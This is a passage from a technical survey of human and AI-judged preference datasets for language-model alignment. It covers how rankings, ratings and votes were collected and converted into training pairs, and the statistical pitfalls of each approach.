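An earlier version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives a total of almost 200,000. Meta collected the data in two waves, in April–May and September–October 2025. The second wave targeted groups that the first had underrepresented.

Three features set the dataset apart from most collections of pairs. It records each person's choices separately and has enough of them per person to study individual taste. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see how opinions on one question are distributed. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of cases. For example, one annotator preferred a response about parenting because it recognized that children develop at their own pace.

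Meta worked hard to catch careless work. Each annotator first completed ten practice conversations, and about 9% of the practice tasks were attention tests in which only one of the four responses had anything to do with the prompt. Someone asking for a school essay might get one essay, a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a cruise. The company removed anyone who failed two of these tests, and more than 350 people in all for failing various checks. OpenAI's 2019 project lacked this kind of supervision. However, attention tests only catch people who aren't reading, and can't show whether someone compared four plausible responses carefully.

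The sample is broader than usual but not representative. Even annotators who chatted in Hindi or Portuguese needed some English, because the instructions and explanations were in English. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Zhang and colleagues therefore selected a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly match each country's targets. They also wanted to match education, but gave up because too many of the available annotators had degrees.

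### Why Meta asked for different responses on purpose

Most preference datasets contain responses that one or more models generated independently. Zhang and colleagues argue that such responses are often too similar for a choice among them to show what people value. For example, they gave GPT-4o the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times. All four answers began with "Of course!" and then asked what was on the user's mind. Someone who would prefer a gentle push to get back to work can't express that by choosing among them.

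To measure how large this problem is, the researchers first had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the responses to reflect different values, and the fourth was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. They described the values using two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

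In every country, people's scores varied widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all of the models' average scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Only 41% of the individual people's scores lay in the region the models covered. Four responses sampled from one model included at least one traditional response in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one survival-oriented response in 30%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably help.

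Community Alignment used negatively correlated sampling to make its responses more varied. In this method, including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. The model wrote all the responses at once, with an instruction to produce responses that "represent diverse values". Although the instruction doesn't name the values, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. The first turn of each conversation offered three responses generated this way and one ordinary response, and later turns offered four generated this way.

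To see whether this affects training, the researchers built three datasets from the prompts in PRISM. The datasets differ only in the source of their responses, which are independent samples from Llama 3.3, independent samples from 21 models, or diverse sets from Llama 3.3. GPT-4o picked the response in each set that best expressed a given value, and the researchers paired that response with each of the other three. They trained a smaller Llama model on the pairs with DPO, then had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the untrained version. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect.

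| Value the model should learn | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Diverse, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The researchers tested four training or prompting methods on two sizes of model for each of the four values, a total of 32 settings. The diverse sets gave the highest win rate in 31 of them. The exception was the smaller model when it was prompted with examples of survival-oriented choices rather than trained on them, where examples from the 21 models worked better (49% against 43%).

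This experiment is good evidence that the choice of responses limits what a model can learn from a dataset, however good the labels are. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because the same model chose the winners and graded the results. It only shows that a model can learn the judge model's idea of traditional or survival values. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they would need to test many more kinds of preference than these two scales before claiming that the method works generally.

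The method probably also helps with best-of-four choices, because diverse sets should contain fewer near-copies of the same response. Near-copies split the votes between them, like the two buses in the standard objection to the Plackett–Luce model. But a model told to be diverse writes responses it would rarely write otherwise, and labels on those responses may be less useful for correcting the faults in its ordinary answers.

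### OpenAI's rankings and the reasons behind them

OpenAI collected full rankings to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Around 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 artificial prompts on sensitive subjects. In one, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their ranking, and rated a list of criteria for a good answer, to which they could add their own.

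OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI changed some passages of the Model Spec as a result.

The two publications differ in the number of prompts because Hitzig and colleagues cleaned the data for CoVal. They used language models to find criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant (some participants had written only "Yes" or "I like this"). After they removed these and the low-quality prompts, 986 of the original study's 1,078 prompts remained. An average of 16.7 people gave their views on each remaining prompt. If all of them also ranked the responses, there are about 16,500 rankings in total.

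The accounts of how the responses were generated are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's 2025 report describes three responses that express different realistic opinions and a fourth from GPT-4o. Hitzig and colleagues write that a model generated several views of the ideal answer and wrote a response for each, and that the researchers then picked four at random. Both describe responses that differ by design, much like Meta's. But if the four were drawn at random, some sets might not include an ordinary GPT-4o response. The pool may have contained one, or the later account may leave out a step. Until OpenAI clarifies this, treating one response in every set as the baseline would be risky.

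CoVal uses the criteria to score any response to the same prompt. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). In the full version, each criterion that a response satisfies contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. For example, a criterion that 16 people rated at 6 on average contributes 12, while one that only its author rated, at 8, contributes 8. The score is the total of these contributions divided by the highest achievable total. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps two to four compatible criteria per prompt and scores a response by the share of them it meets.

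Hitzig and colleagues tested whether these scores predict new rankings. For each of 140 prompts, they had a language model rewrite people's top-ranked response twice, once to meet up to three more criteria and once just to be clearer and more helpful. Then 982 people, 685 from the first study and 297 new participants, ranked the original and the two rewrites.

| Test | CoVal-full | CoVal-core | Chance |
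|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in one person's ranking, new responses | A little over 60% | A little over 60% | 50% |
| Pairs in the crowd's order, new responses | 75% | 76% | 50% |
| Pairs in the crowd's order, original responses | 61% | 58% | 50% |

The first two rows are compatible because people disagree. Suppose 70% of people side with the majority on each pair. A score that gets the majority's order right on 75% of pairs would then match individuals 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). However good its criteria are, a score built to predict the majority can't match individuals much more often than that.

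The third row shows that the criteria predicted the order of the original four responses less well, even though the people who wrote the criteria had just read those responses. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of responses are too different for a direct comparison. The new sets may have been easier, because both rewrites were meant to improve on the original and one was written to satisfy the criteria that determine the score. The 75% may therefore overstate how well CoVal would do with responses from unrelated models.

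The crowd's order in these tests comes from averaging the positions people gave each response. In the example of the nine OpenAssistant volunteers, averaging would have left A and B tied at 1.89, while Tideman's method puts A first. A merged ranking depends partly on the rule used to combine individual rankings, which is a good reason to publish those as well.

OpenAI's sample excludes people who can't read English, and the company describes the work as an early experiment. The prompts are deliberately about disputed questions, so the rankings are of little use for teaching a model to write a clear email.

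### Designers ranking images in pairs

TASTE builds rankings from pairwise choices, without asking anyone to order a whole list. Ten professional designers judged posters, logos, flyers and similar work from four image generators. For each prompt, they compared two images at a time, choosing the left or the right one, until they had covered all six pairs. The designers worked in two groups of five that divided nine criteria between them, including typography, color harmony and whether the image followed the description. With 80 prompts per criterion, this produced 3,600 rankings from 21,600 pairwise judgments.

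Zhu and colleagues combined each set of six judgments into a ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model and sorting the images by estimated strength. They report that the data contains no cycles. Without cycles the model isn't really needed, because counting wins gives the ranking. The best image wins three comparisons, the second wins two, the third wins one, and the last wins none.

The absence of cycles is surprising, though. Judges as variable as those in the egg example, answering each question independently, would produce a cycle in about 9% of triples, or about 1,300 of the 14,400 in TASTE. The designers may have been unusually consistent, or remembered their earlier answers. The software may also have skipped questions whose answers followed from earlier ones, since Zhu and colleagues write that designers continued until their ranking "was settled". If it did, the released pairs are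 less independent than they look.

Individual designers were consistent in their own answers but agreed little with one another. Their agreement on overall preference, corrected for chance, was only about 0.19. Results were clearer for typography and spatial accuracy than for color harmony. A small model could still learn from the data and predicted 61% of pairwise judgments, while none of nine existing judge and scoring models agreed with the majority of designers more than 55% of the time.

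Each designer spent either 13 hours on 320 rankings or 16 hours on 400, which is about 2.4 minutes per ranking, including the time to learn the task. At the average pay of about $90 an hour, one ranking of four images cost around $3.60.

By the strict definition, TASTE is pairwise data, because no single judgment covers more than two images. Unlike in ordinary pairwise data, one person judged every pair in the set, so the full order is that person's. Zhu and colleagues mention ImageReward, an earlier dataset with rankings of four to nine images per prompt, but its public version doesn't show which person gave which ranking.

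### Rankings of countries, films and paintings

The people who contributed to SP-Rank ordered countries by population, films by box-office earnings or paintings by auction price, and never saw a model's response. In some formats, they picked only the top one, two or three items. Hosseini and colleagues recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid up to a dollar for 10 or 12 questions. If the researchers assigned the formats evenly, about 5,300 of the 12,384 records contain a full ranking.

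Most records also include the participant's prediction of how other people would answer. These predictions make it possible to use "surprisingly popular" voting, which favors answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The idea is that experts know both the right answer and the common mistake, so they predict that others will get it wrong, while people who make the mistake expect others to agree with them.

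In one test, participants ranked sets of four items and predicted the most common ranking. The researchers combined the answers into a ranking of all 50 items in each topic. When they used only people's own rankings and scored items by head-to-head wins, the combined ranking had a correlation of 0.13 with the true order. When they also used the predictions, the correlation was 0.54.

These numbers don't carry over to chatbots, because populations and prices have a correct order, whereas two people who disagree about the tone of an answer may both be right. SP-Rank is useful for testing methods of merging rankings before applying those methods to responses. It may also help in studying how people handle different formats, since the researchers assigned the formats at random. Hosseini and colleagues suggest it could also help train reward models, but it is hard to see how it could do so beyond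 testing merging methods, because the data has no responses for a reward model to read.

### Expert judgments of several responses, published as pairs

NADA, by Sencar and colleagues, most of them at research institutions in Qatar, aims to align a model with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Over about a year, seven experts put questions to three language models at once and labeled every answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable. The team had considered showing more models but found that reading more long answers made the work too demanding, which is direct, if informal, evidence that the effort of reading keeps candidate sets short.

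When at least one answer was unacceptable, the experts could write a better one, edit an existing answer or approve one. The researchers then paired each accepted response with the rejected ones, which gave 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts. Nearly 58% of the prompts have two rejected responses and another 34% have three. Grouping the pairs by prompt therefore recovers about 2,050 sets of three or more responses, most with a single accepted response.

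These sets contain less information about the models than their best-of-K form suggests. In 91% of the pairs, the winner is a response that an expert wrote or revised, so it often wasn't among those the experts first judged. A model trained on such pairs might learn to recognize the experts' style along with their principles. The pairs also don't record the difference between "great" and "acceptable", and the experts never ranked the rejected responses against each other.

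So far the preference data has had little measurable effect. Sencar and colleagues added it to a much larger training mixture, where it made up less than 3% of the pairs. In blind tests, the three senior experts preferred the resulting model in 28% of judgments and a model trained only on the experts' written answers in 21%. They called the rest ties or failures. The difference was not statistically significant, and on individual prompts the experts agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Training on the written answers had made a much larger difference. The experts preferred the model trained on those answers to the original model in 51% of judgments, and preferred the original in 14%.

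### Where the public data falls short

Full rankings of model-written text are the scarcest. Collective Alignment 1 has perhaps 16,500 to 18,000 of them, but they cover only 1,078 prompts, compared with the 33,000 used to train InstructGPT's reward model. OpenAssistant has more prompts than Collective Alignment 1, but people wrote most of its replies. Datasets in which people chose one response from several are easier to find. Splitting each choice in Community Alignment into its three pairs would give 699,957 pairs, not far below the 848,965 in the whole RLHFlow mixture. But these choices don't rank the losing responses, so they can't be used to test whether that order matters.

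None of the datasets with model-written text regularly shows people more than four responses. There is therefore almost no public human data for studying how well people rank eight or ten answers, or whether a reward model learns more from longer lists.

The datasets also cover a narrow range of subjects. OpenAI's prompts concern disputed values, and NADA's concern questions that Islamic traditions address. Community Alignment covers everyday requests, such as travel plans, product recommendations and help with writing, as well as topics that annotators chose as reflecting their own values. OpenAssistant is more general, but its prompts are limited to what its volunteers chose to ask in 2023. No dataset in the table focuses on programming, long documents or agents that carry out tasks over many steps.

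The responses also come from models that are no longer current. Llama 3.3 generated all the responses in Community Alignment, and GPT-4o generated at least some of those in OpenAI's study. By January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues were using CoVal to score the newer GPT-5.2. TASTE has the newest responses, which come from image generators released between December 2025 and February 2026.

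## Human ratings and votes that can be turned into rankings

Researchers can also build a ranking by sorting the scores that annotators gave to individual responses to a prompt. Websites where users vote on one another's answers have collected similar scores for years.

### What sorting keeps and loses

Suppose an annotator scores four responses 4, 4, 3 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. These scores order five of the six possible pairs. Responses 1 and 2 each beat responses 3 and 4, and response 3 beats response 4. Responses 1 and 2 are tied. The annotator may have found them equally good, or may have preferred one by less than a full point. In either case, software that requires a winner and a loser can't use the pair.

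Ties are common on short scales. The table shows how often a set of scores would contain no ties if annotators used every point on the scale equally often and scored each response independently.

| Points on the scale | Four responses | Nine responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 94% | 69% |

Real scores tend to bunch around a few values, which produces more ties. But an annotator who sees all the responses together can spread out the scores to avoid ties.

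A second problem is that people use scales differently. Another annotator might have the same opinions as the first but give every response one point more.

| Who scores | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Five ordered pairs, one tie |
| Generous annotator | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | The same five pairs and tie |
| Strict scores 1 and 3, generous scores 2 and 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Six ordered pairs, one of them false |
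| Strict scores 1 and 2, generous scores 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Three ordered pairs, three ties |

The difference does no harm if one person scores the whole set. Dividing the set between the two annotators can create a preference that neither holds, or lose preferences that they share. With a gap of two points, response 3 could even rank above response 1.

When annotators use a rating scale differently, averaging their scores gives more influence to those who use more of the scale. If one annotator gives two responses 3 and 4, and another gives them 5 and 1, the averages are 4 and 2.5, so the second annotator decides the order. Researchers can correct for these differences by subtracting each person's average score and dividing by the spread of their scores, but they need many scores from each person and have to assume that everyone saw responses of similar quality.

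*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) studied judgments of aesthetic quality and found that annotators used the same five-point scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one annotator gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. Rankings from direct comparisons had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's consensus, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. However, annotators also differed in how often they declared ties when comparing items, from never to 26% of the time.

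The same response can also get a different score when people see it next to another one. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored two responses side by side from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the result was inconsistent with the scores the responses had received individually. Some of these inconsistencies may be a tie in one format and a small preference in the other, but the researchers also suspect that people pay attention to different qualities when they compare.

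### PRISM's hidden numbers

The survey for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* asked 1,500 people from 75 countries how they want language models to behave. Of these, 1,396 then chatted with models in late 2023. Participants wrote an opening prompt, received responses from up to four of 21 models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants wouldn't fix on one number and reuse it. The researchers also told the models to write at most 50 words, to reduce participants' fatigue and keep length from affecting the scores.

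The model with the highest score then answered for the rest of the conversation. If two models tied, the software picked one at random. From the second turn on, participants scored two responses sampled from that model. These were more alike than the opening responses and closer in score, so a third or fourth sample would have given participants more to read without adding much contrast.

As a result, PRISM contains far fewer lists than you might expect from its totals. Its 8,011 conversations have 27,172 turns, so about 70% of the turns come after the opening one and offer only two responses. If every later turn had exactly two, about 30,000 of the 68,371 scored responses would come from opening turns, an average of 3.75 per opening turn. Some opening turns have fewer than four responses because a model failed or took more than 30 seconds.

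Unlike a ranking, slider scores show how far apart the responses are and whether the best one was any good. Scores of 82, 79, 40 and 12 give the same ranking as 82, 30, 28 and 25, but only the first set has two good responses. Scores of 14, 12, 9 and 5 would also give that ranking, even though none of the responses is good. The researchers chose sliders partly because they could convert scores to a ranking but not a ranking to scores.

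Exact ties should be rare on such a fine scale, but a gap of one or two points may mean nothing. When the researchers ranked the models, they used a five-point threshold for ties. With this threshold, the scores of 82, 79, 40 and 12 would again give five ordered pairs and one tie.

Larger gaps between scores can also be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored the same model's identical response to the same prompt twice, with results 15 to 90 points apart. The search looked only for gaps of at least 15 points, so we can't infer from it how common they are.

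PRISM acknowledges that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. Scores from different turns aren't equivalent either, because the average rose after the opening turn, once participants were talking to the model they had liked best. Sorting one person's opening-turn responses by score avoids both problems.

It matters less, at least on average, whether the person scoring a response also wrote the prompt. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), outsiders who read PRISM responses gave them almost the same average score as the original participants had. Outsiders who heard the responses as audio scored them about seven points higher. Even when the averages match, outsiders could rank the responses differently. Disagreement is likely because PRISM's researchers asked participants to devote four of their six conversations to their values or to controversial topics.

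### Nvidia's move from four responses to two

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) used one 43-billion-parameter Nvidia model to generate four responses to each of 10,459 prompts. About 200 annotators scored responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each response on its own, and each response had only one annotator.

The researchers preferred scores because the work of scoring grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible comparisons grows with its square. Going from four responses to eight doubles the scores but raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28. Scoring is still less work than ranking when responses are sorted without comparing every pair, and it is easy to divide among annotators. But dividing it means that strict annotators may score some responses and generous annotators others,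 and this difference can't be detected in HelpSteer because only one annotator scored each response.

After quality checks, 37,120 scored responses remained. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, started from 35,331 of them, probably the part intended for training. They kept prompts with at least four responses and drew four at random for each, which gave 7,497 sets containing 85% of the 35,331 responses.

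Chen and colleagues wanted to simulate what happens when developers repeatedly train a model on preferences about its own output, so they needed a preference probability for every pair. For each of the six pairs in a set, they picked one of the five qualities at random and applied the function $\sigma$ to the difference in scores on that quality. A one-point lead gives a probability of 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88.

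Because the quality being compared changes from pair to pair, the preferences can form a cycle. Response 1 might beat response 2 on correctness, response 2 beat response 3 on verbosity, and response 3 beat response 1 on coherence. The researchers found cycles in 118 sets. Another 4,924 sets had a consistent order, and preferences between responses further apart in that order were at least as strong as those between closer ones. The researchers left out the remaining 2,455 sets.

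The method creates these cycles. They don't show that annotators contradicted themselves, because one can always sort four scores for a single quality. Treating higher verbosity as a win is also questionable. Sorting by helpfulness would be a better way to get rankings from HelpSteer, but most sets would probably have ties.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) cut the number of responses per prompt to two to reduce the mental effort of scoring and get better scores. At least three people scored every response, and each was asked to score the two responses one after the other so that the scores would reflect the difference between them. With an average of 3.41 annotators per response, each prompt received about 6.8 sets of scores, compared with four in HelpSteer. The team used the extra scoring to get more opinions on each response instead of covering more responses.

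Responses had also tripled in length, to about 1,500 characters. A typical HelpSteer2 prompt with two responses has 3,700 characters to read, and four responses would have raised this to 6,700.

Chance-corrected agreement on helpfulness started at 0.47. It rose to 0.71 after the team clarified its instructions and removed unreliable annotators, and to 0.79 after it dropped the responses people disagreed about most. Having only two responses to rate wasn't enough to make people consistent, since agreement started low. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, so there is no earlier agreement figure to show whether the change to two responses helped.

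Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped scores for individual responses in *HelpSteer3-Preference* and asked people only which of two responses was better and by how much. They followed the procedure of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which had added direct comparisons to the HelpSteer2 data.

| Dataset | Prompts or pairs | Responses per prompt | Judgment | People per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 10,459 prompts | Up to four | Five scores from 0 to 4 | One |
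| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Two | Five scores from 0 to 4 | Three to five |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 pairs | Two | Comparison with strength | Usually three to five |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | Two | Comparison with strength | Three to five |

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response brings back some of the difficulty with scales. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators hired through one company often called a response "better" or "much better", while those hired through another company to judge the multilingual prompts gave more cautious answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality.

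### Derived pairs against collected pairs

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is a good test of what is lost when scores are turned into rankings, because annotators scored both responses in each pair and then compared them directly. The scores and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90. But about 27% of the pairs had equal helpfulness scores, and in 45.5% of these, annotators still consistently preferred one response. Sorting by score would therefore miss a preference in about 12% of all pairs. In another 7%, the scores differed but the comparisons showed no overall preference.

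The researchers then took a reward model that had learned to predict helpfulness scores and trained it further on each kind of pair separately. The model started at 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Training on the collected pairs raised its RewardBench score to 93.7, while training on pairs derived from the helpfulness scores left it almost unchanged at 92.9.

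The gap of 0.8 points is small for a test with 2,985 questions, where each result has a standard error of roughly half a point. The researchers also used RewardBench itself to choose which version of each model to report. By 2025, Nvidia's team considered the benchmark outdated because the best models scored above 95% and formatting differences revealed the correct answer to some questions.

The difference was larger when the researchers trained a language model directly on the pairs with DPO. The two tests below use a GPT-4 model to compare the trained model's answers with a fixed opponent's.

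| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before DPO | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| After DPO on collected pairs | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| After DPO on derived pairs | 32.6 | 47.7 |

The derived pairs made the model worse on both tests. The collected pairs gave mixed results but outperformed the derived pairs by 7.8 points on AlpacaEval and 5.1 on Arena Hard. The AlpacaEval gap is more than three times its standard error, so the sampling of test questions is unlikely to explain it.

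The reward model that predicted helpfulness scores did about as well on RewardBench as the best one trained on comparisons alone (93.0 against 92.7). This suggests that converting the scores into preferences caused the problem, and that developers who have scores may do better to train on them directly. The experiment had only two responses per prompt, so we don't know whether the extra pairs from four responses would make up for the preferences lost to ties.

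### Ranks and scores for nine answers

In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers ranked responses to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture from most to least appropriate, and also scored each response from 1 to 10. Nine models answered each of the 3,490 questions, which makes 31,410 responses. The published total is about 31,700, and the extra 300 or so may be answers written by people, which the dataset also includes.

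CARE is a rare public source of long lists judged by people, with nine responses per question. Its separate ranking is valuable because nine scores on a ten-point scale will almost always include ties. Guo and colleagues used the scores to build their training data, so anyone who needs a strict order should first check whether the downloadable files contain the ranks.

Only nine people (two Chinese speakers, two Arabic speakers and five Japanese speakers) produced most of the judgments. Another nine each scored the responses to 75 questions as a check. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was between 0.71 and 0.77, so people agreed on roughly 86% to 89% of pairs, ignoring ties. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time.

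This doesn't mean that nine responses are easier to judge than four. The models ranged from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, so many of the differences between their responses were probably obvious, and some questions have a factual answer. The measure may also include pairs of responses to different questions, which would raise it if some questions were much harder than others.

The nine responses to each question form 36 pairs, but Guo and colleagues trained on only one pair per question, the highest-scored response against the lowest. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on Chinese questions from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 10, as graded by GPT-4o.

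### Votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit

Question-and-answer sites offer longer lists and far more of them, at no cost for annotators. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic gave each answer on Stack Exchange, a network of such sites, a score of

$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

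Answers with negative votes got −1. Because of the logarithm, doubling an answer's votes adds about one point, which is also what the asker's approval adds. If a question has four answers with 15, 7, 6 and 1 upvotes, and the asker accepted the second, the scores are 4, 4, 3 and 1, which again make five ordered pairs and one tie. Rounding removes small differences in votes that are probably noise.

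Anthropic prepared 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange in this way. The public Stack Exchange Preferences dataset is similar. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes that dataset's pairs as ordered by a function of an answer's upvotes and whether the asker selected it.

An answer's vote count depends on its timing and position on the page as well as its quality. An answer posted in the first hour has more time to collect votes than one posted the next day. Sites also tend to show popular answers near the top, where more people can see and vote for them, so an early lead can grow. Voters don't have to read every answer, so the total combines votes from people who saw different parts of the list.

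*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset as 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit communities. The dataset's creators counted one comment as better than another only if it had a higher score and was not posted earlier. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that this rule is meant to prevent a bias toward older comments, though the correction is partial.

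| Comment | Posted at | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 120 |
| B | 10:00 | 45 |
| C | 14:00 | 80 |
| D | 16:00 | 10 |

Sorting the comments by score gives the order A, C, B, D. But A was posted first, so its higher score may be due to having more time to collect votes, and the same goes for B's and C's leads over D. The rule accepts only one of the six pairs, C over B, because C scored higher despite being posted four hours later. The rule would give a full ranking only if every comment had scored higher than all the earlier ones. It makes individual pairs more trustworthy but leaves too few to rank most lists.

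The rule also can't correct for everything that affects visibility. If a post became popular in the afternoon, comment C may have had more readers in its first hour than B had all morning. Because the rule never accepts an earlier comment as the winner, a model trained on the pairs could also learn to prefer features typical of later comments, such as references to what others have already said.

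Popular posts can also be overrepresented, since 20 comments form 190 pairs. Researchers usually limit the data to five pairs per post, according to *VPO* (2024). A pair label alone doesn't distinguish 1,000 votes against 10 from 11 against 10, so *VPO* also used vote counts to estimate how strong each preference was. On Reddit, these counts are upvotes minus downvotes plus one.

More recent projects still turn votes into pairs. *WorldPM* (2025) took two random answers with different vote totals from each post on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. *PrefPalette* (2025) extracted 10,000 pairs of comments from each of 680 Reddit communities, about 6.8 million pairs in all. A single post could have many more than two answers or comments. But people wrote them, so they are a poor match for a developer who wants to rank a model's own responses.

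## Rankings written by judge models

To get ordered lists of their models' responses, developers can use another language model as a judge. They give it a prompt, one or more responses and judging criteria, and it returns a ranking or ratings. Computing time, rather than an annotator's patience, then limits how long a list can be.

To build these datasets, developers gather prompts, have several models answer each one, have the judge rate or rank the answers, and filter and store the results. Two datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, established this procedure. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the construction of the first dataset, which supplied the most pairs to the RLHFlow mixture. Nectar, which was used to train the chatbot Starling, has seven responses per prompt, according to The Decoder's *Starling 7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*.

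Two releases from 2026 have much longer lists. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 models answer UltraFeedback's prompts. The Apertus project, which builds open language models at ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, had 24 models answer about 260,000 prompts (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*). Both used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as the judge.

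| Dataset | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Judge | What the judge produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 | 4, from a pool of 17 models | GPT-4 | Ratings from 1 to 5 on four qualities, with reasons |
| Nectar | 183,000 | 7 | GPT-4 | A ranking |
| ActiveUltraFeedback | 60,829 | 30 | Qwen3-235B | Fractional scores from 1 to 5 on four qualities |
| Apertus 1.5 | 259,922 | 24 | Qwen3-235B | Fractional scores from 1 to 5 on four qualities |

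VLFeedback applies UltraFeedback's design to questions about images. Models that accept both images and text answer the questions, and a version of GPT-4 that can read images rates the answers.

### Gathering the prompts

The prompts usually come from existing collections. Cui and colleagues drew on six, chosen to test the four qualities GPT-4 would rate: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They took every question in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the questions in FalseQA's training set, which rest on false premises. They added 20,000 prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users shared, 20,000 from two collections of synthetic instructions, and a sample of traditional language tasks. They deliberately left out safety prompts, and every conversation has one turn.

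Borrowed prompts can overlap with the tests researchers later use to measure progress. Cui and colleagues removed 48 prompts that matched their own three test sets, but they didn't check other test sets thoroughly. Their original dataset includes all of TruthfulQA, so a model trained on it has already seen that test's questions. Melikidze and colleagues used a cleaned version, which is why they have about 3,100 fewer prompts.

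Apertus took its prompts from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a preference dataset made for the open model Olmo, and discarded the responses and labels. These prompts are more technical than those in the human datasets described earlier. After filtering, about 17% concern code, 11% mathematics and 11% safety, and another 15% set exact requirements for format or content. UltraFeedback supplied 9% of the prompts.

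Researchers keep reusing UltraFeedback's prompts because they cover many kinds of request and allow comparisons with earlier results. The original responses are outdated because the 17 models that wrote them included Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, which are now far behind even small models. But the prompts don't depend on the models that first answered them, so researchers can keep the prompts and replace everything else.

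However, new responses alone are not enough to improve training. Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on random pairs of responses from their 30 newer models, labeled by their newer judge. Its average score on four tests rose by 4.6 points, compared with 3.7 for training on UltraFeedback's original pairs. A reward model gained 27.8 points when trained on the new pairs and 29.5 when trained on the original ones, a difference the researchers consider too small to be meaningful. Which responses were paired had a much larger effect.

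### Drawing the responses

For each prompt, Cui and colleagues picked four of their 17 models at random, so each model answered about a quarter of the prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page, which presents the data as a grid of models and prompts, shows 24% of the cells filled. A set of four may include GPT-4 and Bard or consist entirely of weak models, so the top-ranked response is not always a good one. In the two 2026 datasets, nearly every model answered every prompt, so the same models appear in each ranking.

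A pool of different models can also create a false link between style and quality. If all the good responses came from one family of models, a reward model could learn to recognize that family's phrasing. Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this by including models of several sizes from the same series, so that similar styles would appear at different levels of quality.

They also varied the responses by giving each model a short instruction before the prompt, such as to be truthful or helpful. Melikidze and colleagues kept this step but dropped the instructions that asked models to state their confidence, because a judge might lower a response's score just for expressing doubt.

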